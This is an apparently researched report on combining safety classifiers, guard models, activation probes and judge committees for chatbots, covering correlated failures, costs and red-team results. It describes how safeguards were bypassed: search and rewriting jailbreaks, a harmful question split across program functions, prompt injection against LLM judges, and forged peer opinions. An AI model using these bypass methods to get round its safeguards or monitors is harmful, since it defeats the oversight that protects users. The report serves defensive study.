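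Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of the 100 behaviours the search attack obtained with each safeguard in place, then calculated the correlation between each pair of safeguards. Some behaviours are easier to obtain than others, which would produce a correlation even between unrelated safeguards. As a control, they compared separate runs of the attack on the unprotected model. The three pairs of runs had correlations of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, averaging 0.620.

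No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that control. Among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. The highest was only 0.026 above the control average, much less than the difference between the control's own estimates. Without the control, these correlations would have looked like evidence of shared blind spots. The six pairs with the guard model had correlations of 0.014 to 0.110, but the guard failed too rarely for these figures to be very informative.

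The safeguards were still far from independent. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each behaviour could be obtained from the unprotected model, the average correlation among the 15 pairs of safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Much of the apparent overlap therefore came from differences between behaviours rather than from particular combinations of safeguards. In their statistical model, behaviour explained 69% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, so the retry table is a poor fit for repeated attempts at one behaviour.

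The rewriting attack gave a similar result, with one pair of safeguards only 0.030 above its control average of 0.296. On Llama 2, the search attack succeeded so rarely without safeguards that the control estimates ranged from 0.171 to 0.504. No pair of safeguards had exceeded the Llama 2 control after two control runs, but this apparent confirmation disappeared after a third, which shows that two control runs are not enough.

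### Whether two safeguards miss the same prompt

To compare the safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each one on the same 800 prompts. The prompts came from one run of the search attack, with 100 aimed at each safeguard and 100 at the unprotected model. The joint-miss identity describes this situation.

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe did not block a single prompt, so with either one the user received the unprotected model's reply every time. They therefore had a correlation of 1.000 with each other and with having no safeguard at all, which doesn't show that they share a blind spot. The token-anomaly filter blocked 7 prompts, the middle-layer probe blocked 30, and the guard model blocked 786.

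The thresholds were at least part of the problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the filters and probes to block 1% of a set of ordinary instructions, and at that setting four of them did almost nothing against these attacks. Reporting only the correlations between pairs would have hidden this. Testing the unprotected model on the same prompts shows which safeguards contribute anything.

### Attacks on the whole system

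Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked complete combinations of detectors, in which a block by any one detector stopped the prompt. They compared the result with a prediction from the separate tests, which was the share of behaviours for which the attack had got past every detector individually.

| System on Vicuna | Attack success | Prediction | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2.3% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
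| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly filter | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and perturb-and-vote | 66% | 59% | 65% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six weaker safeguards together reduced attack success to 57.3%, compared with 64.7% for the best of them alone. If they had failed independently, attack success would have been about 14%, the product of the attack success rates against each safeguard.

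The prediction was too optimistic in every row without the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between safeguards, but chance in the attack could explain much of the gap for pairs. The prediction counts a behaviour only if two separate searches both obtained it, but a real attacker has to succeed only once against the whole system. For two searches against the unprotected model, with a 74% success rate and a correlation of 0.620, the same method would predict a success rate of 67%, even though there is no second safeguard.

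Interactions between the safeguards are a better explanation for the false refusals. When run separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of the 100 harmless prompts between them, but when run together they refused 83, including 23 that none had refused alone. The refusal-priming prompt and perturb-and-vote both change what the chat model reads, so combining them can cause refusals that neither causes separately. On 400 prompts from OR-Bench, which collects harmless requests that models tend to refuse, the full system refused 398 (99.5%), compared with a predicted 90%.

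The guard model alone let through 9 of 300 search attacks and refused 26% of the harmless prompts. Adding the other six safeguards stopped two more attacks, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, but raised false refusals to 83%. On Llama 2, the full system stopped all 300 search attacks but also refused every harmless prompt in both collections. Llama 2 with no safeguards already refused half of the 100 matched prompts.

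### Why the results don't rule out layering

The joint-miss identity shows that a second safeguard can help even when its misses are correlated with the first's. In this study, though, most safeguards caught almost nothing from the search attack, so there was little protection to combine. The test provides less evidence about several effective safeguards, because their failures are too rare to compare without many more attacks.

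The strength of the safeguards mattered more than their number. Perturb-and-vote reduced the search attack's success from 74% to 65%, so it stopped about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Even if each added layer independently stopped an eighth of the remaining attacks, it would take about 25 layers to match the guard model's 3%. An operator with several weak filters would probably gain more from replacing one with a strong classifier than from adding another weak one.

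But the guard model's weakness against the rewriting attack shows why it is dangerous to rely on one strong layer. The refusal-priming prompt did nothing against the search attack but reduced the rewriting attack's success rate from 22% to 7%. The likelihood filter blocked none of the search attack's prompts but blocked all 100 prompts that contained an older attack's string of improbable text. A safeguard that seems redundant against one attack can therefore be the most useful layer against another. The refusal-priming prompt would still be hard to justify, because its false-refusal rate was 39%.

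Adding a layer for each kind of attack is reasonable if the layer works against that attack and refuses few harmless requests. The operator then has to attack the complete system and measure its false refusals, because testing the parts separately can miss interactions between them. These results come from single-request conversations with two small models from 2023, so the percentages are unlikely to apply to current commercial systems.

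### When the grader's own votes split

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested repeated sampling as a way to grade replies. A language-model judge graded each distinct reply five times, and they used the majority verdict. One of them then labelled 618 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. These included all 341 replies in the main experiment on which the five verdicts had split, and 80 on which they had been unanimous.

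When the verdicts split, the majority agreed with the human label 56% of the time, which is no better than chance given how often the judge and the annotator each called a reply harmful (kappa = 0.01). Unanimous verdicts agreed with the human label 79% of the time. The annotator's inconsistency cannot explain most of the disagreement, because the same person repeated 93% of 124 earlier labels on a second look.

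For these replies, a three-to-two majority was almost no help in predicting what a person would decide. Sending such cases to human reviewers would be more useful than taking more samples from the same judge. The evidence comes from one annotator who had helped design the study, and someone else might have applied a different standard for harm.

The judge had declined to grade the remaining 197 replies in the sample. Across the main experiment and the rewriting attack, it declined to grade 240 of 8,003 replies, most of them from the search attack. A second model judged 167 of the 240 to be harmful. Counting every declined reply as harmless would have understated the search attack's success by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards. A voting rule therefore has to specify what happens when a voter declines to vote.

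The grading errors did not change the finding about pairs of safeguards. When Alotaibi and Ahmed replaced the original grades with human labels where they had them, attack success rose by at most 6 points for any safeguard. The control correlation became 0.594, and none of the 15 pairs without the guard model exceeded it.

### Judge committees facing injected instructions

An attacker can also target the judges by adding instructions to the text under review. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a review of 45 studies by Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), treats judges as both a defence and a target that needs protection.

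Maloyan tested whether a committee of different models could resist such instructions. The judges graded or compared answers, and an attack succeeded if it changed a score by at least two points or reversed a comparison. The table gives results for an attack that adapted to the judge's responses. Most of these results have a margin of error of 6 or 7 percentage points.

| Judge or committee | Attack success |
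|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 42.9% |
| Committee of three | 39.4% |
| Committee of five | 26.8% |
| Committee of seven | 19.3% |

Maloyan measures the benefit against Gemma 3 4B, the most vulnerable judge, which makes the committees look especially good. A committee of three did about as well as Claude 3 Opus alone. The committee of seven cut attack success to less than half of Claude 3 Opus's rate, but needed seven times as many model calls. The larger committees also did better than three text filters combined, which left attack success at 42.1%.

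The jury theorem does not explain this result. If a judge counts as right when it resists the attack, only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were right more than half the time. If the five judges in the table formed a committee and an attack affected each one independently at its listed rate, the attack would change the majority verdict about 66% of the time. Maloyan measured only 26.8% for a committee of five.

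Maloyan's explanation is that an attack built for one model works only partly on others. Between 50% and 63% of attacks transferred between the open-weight models. In preliminary tests, committees from a single model family gave less protection, which fits that explanation. But the explanation also suggests that an attacker who optimises against the committee's combined verdict might succeed much more often than 19.3% of the time, by searching for text that affects a majority of its members. The theorem about robust majorities would help only if most members resisted every change the attacker could make.

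### Keeping the votes separate

Some panels let their members read each other's opinions before the final vote. This can spread useful information, but it also lets an attacker influence several judges with one false statement. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (Shu, 2026) tested seven models from different companies on comparing answers to questions about images. On the larger of two datasets, false statements presented as another judge's opinion overturned 35.4% of the verdicts that had been correct. The rate for individual judges ranged from 17.1% to 47.9%.

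Shu tested a defence that uses votes collected before the judges see anyone else's opinion. If a quoted opinion conflicts with the majority of the other judges' independent answers, the system discards the opinion and keeps the judge's original verdict. The defence blocked 84.9% of the false statements and wrongly discarded 4.9% of the genuine correct ones. It reduced the accuracy loss caused by false statements from 20.3 percentage points to 0.5.

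The check works only if the attacker cannot change the independent answers and most of them are right. When the judges share a mistake, the check passes false statements that agree with it and rejects true ones that contradict it. Shu's task was comparing answers about images, so the percentages may differ for harm labels. For a safety panel, the simplest precaution is to record every judge's verdict before any judge sees another's, and to keep those records where the text under review cannot alter them.

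## Deployed classifier systems and their costs

A chatbot company has to judge every exchange while the user waits, so it can rarely afford to run several large models on all its traffic. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each described a cheaper system that combines detectors in a cascade and uses detectors that read the chat model's internal activations.

### Anthropic's four systems

Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions of Constitutional Classifiers, the safeguards that Anthropic uses to stop its chatbot from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains these classifiers on synthetic text generated from written rules about what the chatbot may and may not do.

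The first version has one classifier for the prompt and a smaller one for the reply. Attackers got past it by splitting a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and telling the model to reassemble it. The second version uses a single exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the prompt. The third version first runs a classifier about a third of the size and passes roughly 10% of traffic to the larger one.

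The fourth version, which Anthropic calls production-grade, replaces that first classifier with a linear probe. As the chat model processes each token, it computes thousands of numbers (its activations) at every layer. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a harm score. It smooths the score over recent tokens so that one odd token cannot trigger a block. The chat model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

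The probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system computes

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

and blocks the exchange if the result is above a threshold. Both scores are log-odds, where 0 means a 50% probability of harm. If the probe gives 2 (88%) and the classifier gives −1 (27%), the combined score is 0.65 (66%). A strong alarm from the probe can therefore outweigh mild doubt from the classifier, which could not happen in a cascade where the second stage alone decides.

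| System | Compute (first system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

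Anthropic estimates that the last system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. The original Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, added 23.7%. The percentage would be higher for a smaller chat model, because the chat model would cost less to run while the second-stage classifier would cost the same.

### Why the probe adds more than a second text classifier

Cunningham and colleagues tested pairs of detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get harmful answers. They set every detector and pair to the same false-alarm rate by having each flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier gave the lowest attack success rate, well below that of either alone. Averaging the scores of the two text classifiers helped only a little.

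The researchers also ranked the exchanges by each detector's score. The two text classifiers' rankings resembled each other more than the probe's ranking resembled the Haiku classifier's. All three detectors had trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. A text classifier has to decode a disguised request itself. The probe uses the activations of the model that is answering, which must decode the request to answer usefully. The decoded meaning may show up in those activations even when a smaller classifier misses it in the text. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly.

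Probes that read a model's activations are not necessarily robust. Those in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment gave no protection against the search attack, although they used only one part of a much older model. In Anthropic's tests, a probe that used all layers let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that used fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so equal false-alarm rates on WildChat do not mean equal rates for chemists and biologists.

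The ensemble results slightly overstate performance, because the researchers chose each pair's weights to minimise attack success on the same exchanges they used for testing. But equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so the tuning cannot explain much of that pair's advantage.

### How firm the attack results are

For each system, Anthropic paid outside testers to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. A strategy was a serious vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions. Language models graded the answers, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer.

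The last system's rate is about a quarter of the first system's, but it is based on only one vulnerability. If both systems had the same true rate, the last system would have one or none of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two tests about 15% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the last system is 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts, which includes the first system's rate of 0.0187. Attempts by the same tester are also not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

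The evidence for exchange classification in general is somewhat better. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first system. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in favour of the newer systems would occur 4% to 5% of the time.

The tests also differed in their chat models, questions and rewards. The first system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the last guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that robustness depends mainly on the classifier, but a newer chat model may also refuse more attacks by itself. Before testing the third system, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards.

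Testers found four strategies that got the first system to answer all eight questions, and one that did so with the second. Paid testers found none that worked on the third or fourth, but experts outside the reward programme broke the third this way, with substantial effort and automated tools. The fourth system's result is encouraging after an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, though an effort like the experts' might break it too.

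The reduction in compute is much more certain than the gain in robustness. The fourth system uses 3.5% of the first system's compute, and the tests showed no sign that it is easier to attack.

### Two baselines for refusals

Anthropic reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% rate is from the original 2025 system. Cunningham and colleagues measured the table's 0.073% rate on a later implementation of the same two-classifier design, during its first week on real traffic. Against that baseline, the fall is only 32%.

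On ten million exchanges a day, the original system would refuse about 38,000 and the later implementation 7,300. The production-grade system would refuse 5,000, more than the two-stage cascade's 3,600. Moving from the cascade to the probe saved compute but did not reduce refusals.

Changes in traffic may partly explain these small differences. The figure for the production-grade system comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which it ran alongside the live service and scored conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on its verdicts. The rates in the table also count everything a system flagged, including real attacks, so the share of harmless exchanges refused is somewhat lower.

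### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The results informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. These requests are hard to classify because attackers and defenders ask similar questions about the same software flaws.

A simple linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code barely changes the average. Training on very long prompts would help, but it was 22 times as expensive. The researchers instead designed a probe that scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a classifier.

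| Test prompts | Error | Simple linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | false alarm | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | false alarm | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long harmless prompts | false alarm | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attack requests | miss | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts | miss | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
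| Attacks spread over several turns | miss | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | miss | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks hidden in a narrative | miss | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The improved probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash. The probe is better on harmless security questions and known jailbreaks, while Flash is better on conversations that gradually turn malicious and attacks hidden in stories. These different strengths make them good candidates for combining.

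The researchers' cascade uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high, and sends prompts with scores in between to Flash. Passing about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either detector alone. Even a cascade that cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash did better than Flash. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is clearer than the improvement in accuracy.

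Google's system uses the "believe the extreme" rule from medical testing, so its probe can block a prompt without a second check. Anthropic's system instead sends every suspicious exchange to a second classifier.

The false-alarm rates in the table come from test sets chosen to differ from the training data, so they do not measure how often Gemini refuses ordinary users. Kramár and colleagues also say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

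### OpenAI's two-tier filter

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the two-tier filter OpenAI used in July 2026 for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. The first tier only checks whether a conversation is about one of these subjects. The two larger models in the GPT-5.6 family have two kinds of topic classifier, one based on activations and one carried over from earlier releases. If any classifier flags the content, a second-tier model trained to reason about safety compares the reply with a detailed list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

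A student who asks about viruses will often trigger the topic classifier, but the second tier can still allow the answer, so the any-flag rule does little harm here.

OpenAI tested the whole filter on difficult examples that included borderline cases from real traffic.

| Subject | Prompts caught | Replies caught | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

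If the last column counts an example as caught when the filter flags either the prompt or the reply, the two checks often miss the same examples. If their misses were independent, 1.3% of the biology examples and 5.1% of the cybersecurity examples would get past both, but the actual figures are 5.2% and 19.4%. Checking both the prompt and the reply catches less than one percentage point more of the cybersecurity examples than checking the reply alone. The card gives no false-alarm rate for these results, so they don't show how well the filter separates harmful from harmless content.

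The UK AI Security Institute's testers were more successful at getting past the classifiers than the test examples were. In every round of testing, they found jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity requests, often within hours. They had help that real attackers would not have, including the exact policy wording, the second tier's written reasoning and immediate feedback on the classifiers' labels. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expected to find similar ones.

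OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for jailbreaks automatically. With the best jailbreak, the model solved 83% of a set of hacking tasks when nothing blocked it, 10% with the safeguards on, and none after further changes to the safeguards. The last result covers only that jailbreak, so it is weak evidence of how the filter would handle an attack that adapts to the changes.

Filters of this kind also inconvenience users. OpenAI says that its cybersecurity safeguards for the largest GPT-5.6 model block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and admits that this creates friction for legitimate users. It lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, which makes false alarms less disruptive but not less frequent.

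According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total compute in some launches, which is equivalent to adding 19% to the compute used for everything else. Those launches included systems that check images and video step by step, so the figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 1%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) describes a different kind of monitoring, which checks whether the model itself takes unauthorised actions. This monitoring covers all outside use in which the model operates tools and comes "with significant compute cost", though OpenAI gives no percentage.

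### Repeated sampling on Meta's moderation tasks

Meta has published unusually direct evidence on whether extra votes are worth their cost in moderation. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested models on three kinds of policy violation, using data from Meta's products. The tests were offline, so they do not measure the live platform's error rates.

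On one task, the researchers took up to 32 samples per item and counted how often at least half the samples were right. They did this for a model trained on labelled examples, then again after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of having it copy examples.

| Model | 1 sample | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled examples | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 0.82 | 0.83 |

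A single call to the better-trained model scored higher than a vote over 32 calls to the weaker one. Extra samples raised the weaker model's score by 5 percentage points and the stronger model's by only 1. The measure slightly favours the 32-sample votes because it counts a 16–16 tie as correct.

Repeated sampling also gives operators more useful thresholds to choose from. A model that reasons before it answers tends to reach a firm conclusion, so its scores bunch near 0 and 1. Averaging the scores from several lines of reasoning spreads them out. Liu and colleagues measured the share of violations the model caught when 90% of its flags were right. Compared with one answer at temperature 0, a single sample at temperature 1 caught 3 percentage points more, while four samples and 32 samples each caught 5 points more.

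Changing the prompt had a far larger effect on another task. The researchers asked the model to make a first decision, answer several specific questions about the content and then decide again, all in a single reply. This raised the share of violations caught at that precision from 5% to 59%.

Better training requires labels, which are slow to produce. Liu and colleagues report that training expert reviewers takes a couple of months, after which they produce a few hundred labels a week. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand takes several more months and costs at least ten times as much. With reinforcement learning, a few hundred examples often worked as well as tens of thousands did with ordinary training.

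The researchers also used repeated sampling to choose training data, so the extra samples were needed only once. They sampled a model six times on each of 677 training examples and kept the 61 on which its answers differed. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set. As in NVIDIA's experiment with reasoning guards, the finished model needed only one call per item.

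### What a vote costs

A vote among five samples requires five model calls. Running them in parallel saves time, because the verdict is ready when the slowest call finishes, but it doesn't reduce the total computation. If the server caches the processed prompt, later samples take less computation because the server only has to generate their text.

Repeated sampling is rarely useful for a guard model that answers in one word. A single call can return the model's probability of writing "unsafe", which is the share of "unsafe" answers that repeated sampling at temperature 1 would approach. More samples add information only when the model writes out its reasoning first, because each sample can then follow a different argument.

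An operator can make a majority vote of five cheaper by stopping once three labels match, because further calls cannot change the result. If each sample gives the same label 95% of the time, the vote ends after three calls 85.8% of the time, after four 12.9% and after five 1.4%, for an average of 3.16 calls. If each sample is equally likely to give either label, the three probabilities are 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%, and the average is 4.13 calls.

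But making the calls one at a time is slow. A compromise is to make three calls in parallel and add the other two only if the first three disagree. This takes at most two rounds and averages 3.29 calls at 95% consistency.

The number of calls saved by stopping early also depends on the voting rule. Under any-flag, the system can stop as soon as one sample flags a message, but it needs all five samples to clear one. If each sample has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless message, harmless messages take 4.5 calls on average. Under unanimity, one "safe" verdict clears the message, so the average is 1.05. Since most traffic is harmless, any-flag requires the most calls overall.

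### The arithmetic of cascades

The cost of a two-stage cascade, as a share of the cost of running the second stage on all traffic, is the first stage's price relative to the second's plus the share of traffic it passes on. If the first stage costs a third as much as the second and passes on 10% of traffic, the cascade's relative cost is 0.33 + 0.10, or 43%. This matches Anthropic's third system, in which the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total cost.

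Passing on less traffic would not save much more compute, because the first stage alone uses 33%. Reducing the compute used by the first stage saves more. With a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, the total falls from 43% to about 5.5%. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold saving for their fourth system.

Cascades explain only part of Anthropic's savings. The third system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, but a newer second-stage classifier and better software would have cut the cost threefold even without a first stage.

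The table gives the cost of several arrangements in full-price calls per 1,000 messages.

| Arrangement | Calls per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|
| Vote of five on everything | 5,000 |
| Vote of five with early stopping, 95% consistency | 3,160 |
| One call on everything | 1,000 |
| First stage at a third of the price, 10% passed on | 433 |
| Probe, 5.5% passed on, vote of five | 275 |
| Probe, 5.5% passed on, one call | 55 |

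Taking a vote of five samples on only the suspicious messages costs about a quarter as much as making one call on every message. This is the cheapest place for an operator to use voting, and samples are also most likely to differ on borderline messages. The extra votes cannot catch anything the probe has already let through.

### Speed and free votes

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) measured how long guard models take to run on one A100, a common data-centre processor. The paper's own model has only 0.3 billion parameters and produces all its labels at once instead of generating them as text.

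| Guard model | Parameters | Time for a short text | Time for a text of 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 26 ms | 73 ms |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 85 ms | 314 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 426 ms | 486 ms |

ShieldGemma is faster than Qwen3Guard, despite being more than three times as large, because it outputs a single word. Five Qwen3Guard calls would take more than two seconds in sequence, but in parallel they could take little longer than a single call. GLiGuard was slightly less accurate than Qwen3Guard, with an average F1 of 87.7 against 88.7 on prompts and 82.7 against 84.1 on replies (out of 100).

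GLiGuard's developers ran this comparison, and it may make the larger models look slower than they are. A version of Qwen3Guard with half the parameters was no faster than the 8-billion-parameter version and did not speed up when it processed several texts together, which suggests a problem with the test software.

GLiGuard also shows that extra votes can reduce performance even when they need almost no extra compute. In one pass, it labels a prompt as safe or unsafe, assigns harm categories and identifies jailbreak techniques. Using the harm categories as a second vote, and flagging a prompt if either vote flagged it, raised average F1 on prompts from 87.0 to 87.7. But on one benchmark with many borderline prompts, F1 fell from 73.0 to 69.0, and adding the jailbreak labels as a third vote lowered it to 66.9. Zaratiana and colleagues attribute the fall to false alarms.

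### Sending uncertain cases to a second check

Escalation works only if the first model is less confident when it is wrong. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, using 3,689 posts from Bluesky and two models, Jev and Laya, that return a label and a confidence score instead of generating text. The models also received five similar posts with their past moderation decisions.

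Jev was right on 86.7% of all posts. Its confidence was at least 0.8 on 71.9% of them, and it was right on 94.3% of those. It was right on only about 67% of the remaining posts, which contained 69% of its errors. A reviewer who checked only these posts, 28% of the total, could correct more than two thirds of the errors but would miss the rest, which Jev made with high confidence.

Laya's confidence was useless for this purpose. It was at least 0.8 on 19.2% of posts, and Laya was right on 63.4% of those, compared with 66.0% of all posts. Operators need to test a model's confidence on labelled examples before relying on it.

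A platform could not have people check 28% of its posts. For a million posts, that would be 281,000 reviews, or more than 2,300 hours of work at an assumed 30 seconds each. About 30% of the posts in this test were unsafe, far more than in ordinary traffic, so the share of uncertain cases on a real platform may be smaller. Even so, a stronger model would have to handle most of them, and people would review only the rest. OpenAI reduces the work further by reviewing accounts instead of single messages. Accounts that cross certain risk thresholds may get a deeper automated review, and in some cases a person examines them. This also makes repeated attempts riskier for attackers, because each blocked attempt adds to the account's record.

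### When extra votes pay for themselves

Whether voting is worthwhile depends on price, which differs enormously between small guard models and large commercial ones. In the speed test, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard processed 19 texts a second in batches of 16. At that rate, a million texts would take about 14.6 GPU-hours. Assuming illustrative rates of $2 an hour for a GPU and $20 an hour for a reviewer, one pass over a million texts costs $29, and a 30-second review of one text costs 17 cents.

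Four extra passes over a million items would then cost $117, as much as about 700 reviews. Voting would save money if it spared reviewers more than 700 of those items without causing more misses. The governance-proposal detector costs $0.016 per pass, and at that price the four extra passes would cost $64,000, as much as 384,000 reviews. Voting on every item would then almost never save money, although voting on a small set of suspicious items still might.

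When the same errors recur in every sample, money is usually better spent on a better single model than on more votes, as Meta's results show. Training is a one-time cost, while each vote adds to the cost of every message. The better model need not be larger. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports the same F1, 82.9%, for the 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter versions of its reasoning monitor on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. On ToxicChat, the smaller version scored slightly higher, 79.9% against 79.3%. The report adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform these monitors.

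If training isn't possible, escalating suspicious messages to a second-stage model is the next cheapest option. An operator who escalates 5.5% of messages can use a second-stage model that costs 18 times as much per call as the current classifier without spending more than before. The same money could buy 18 votes from the current classifier on each suspicious message, but in Meta's test nearly all the benefit of voting came from the first four votes.
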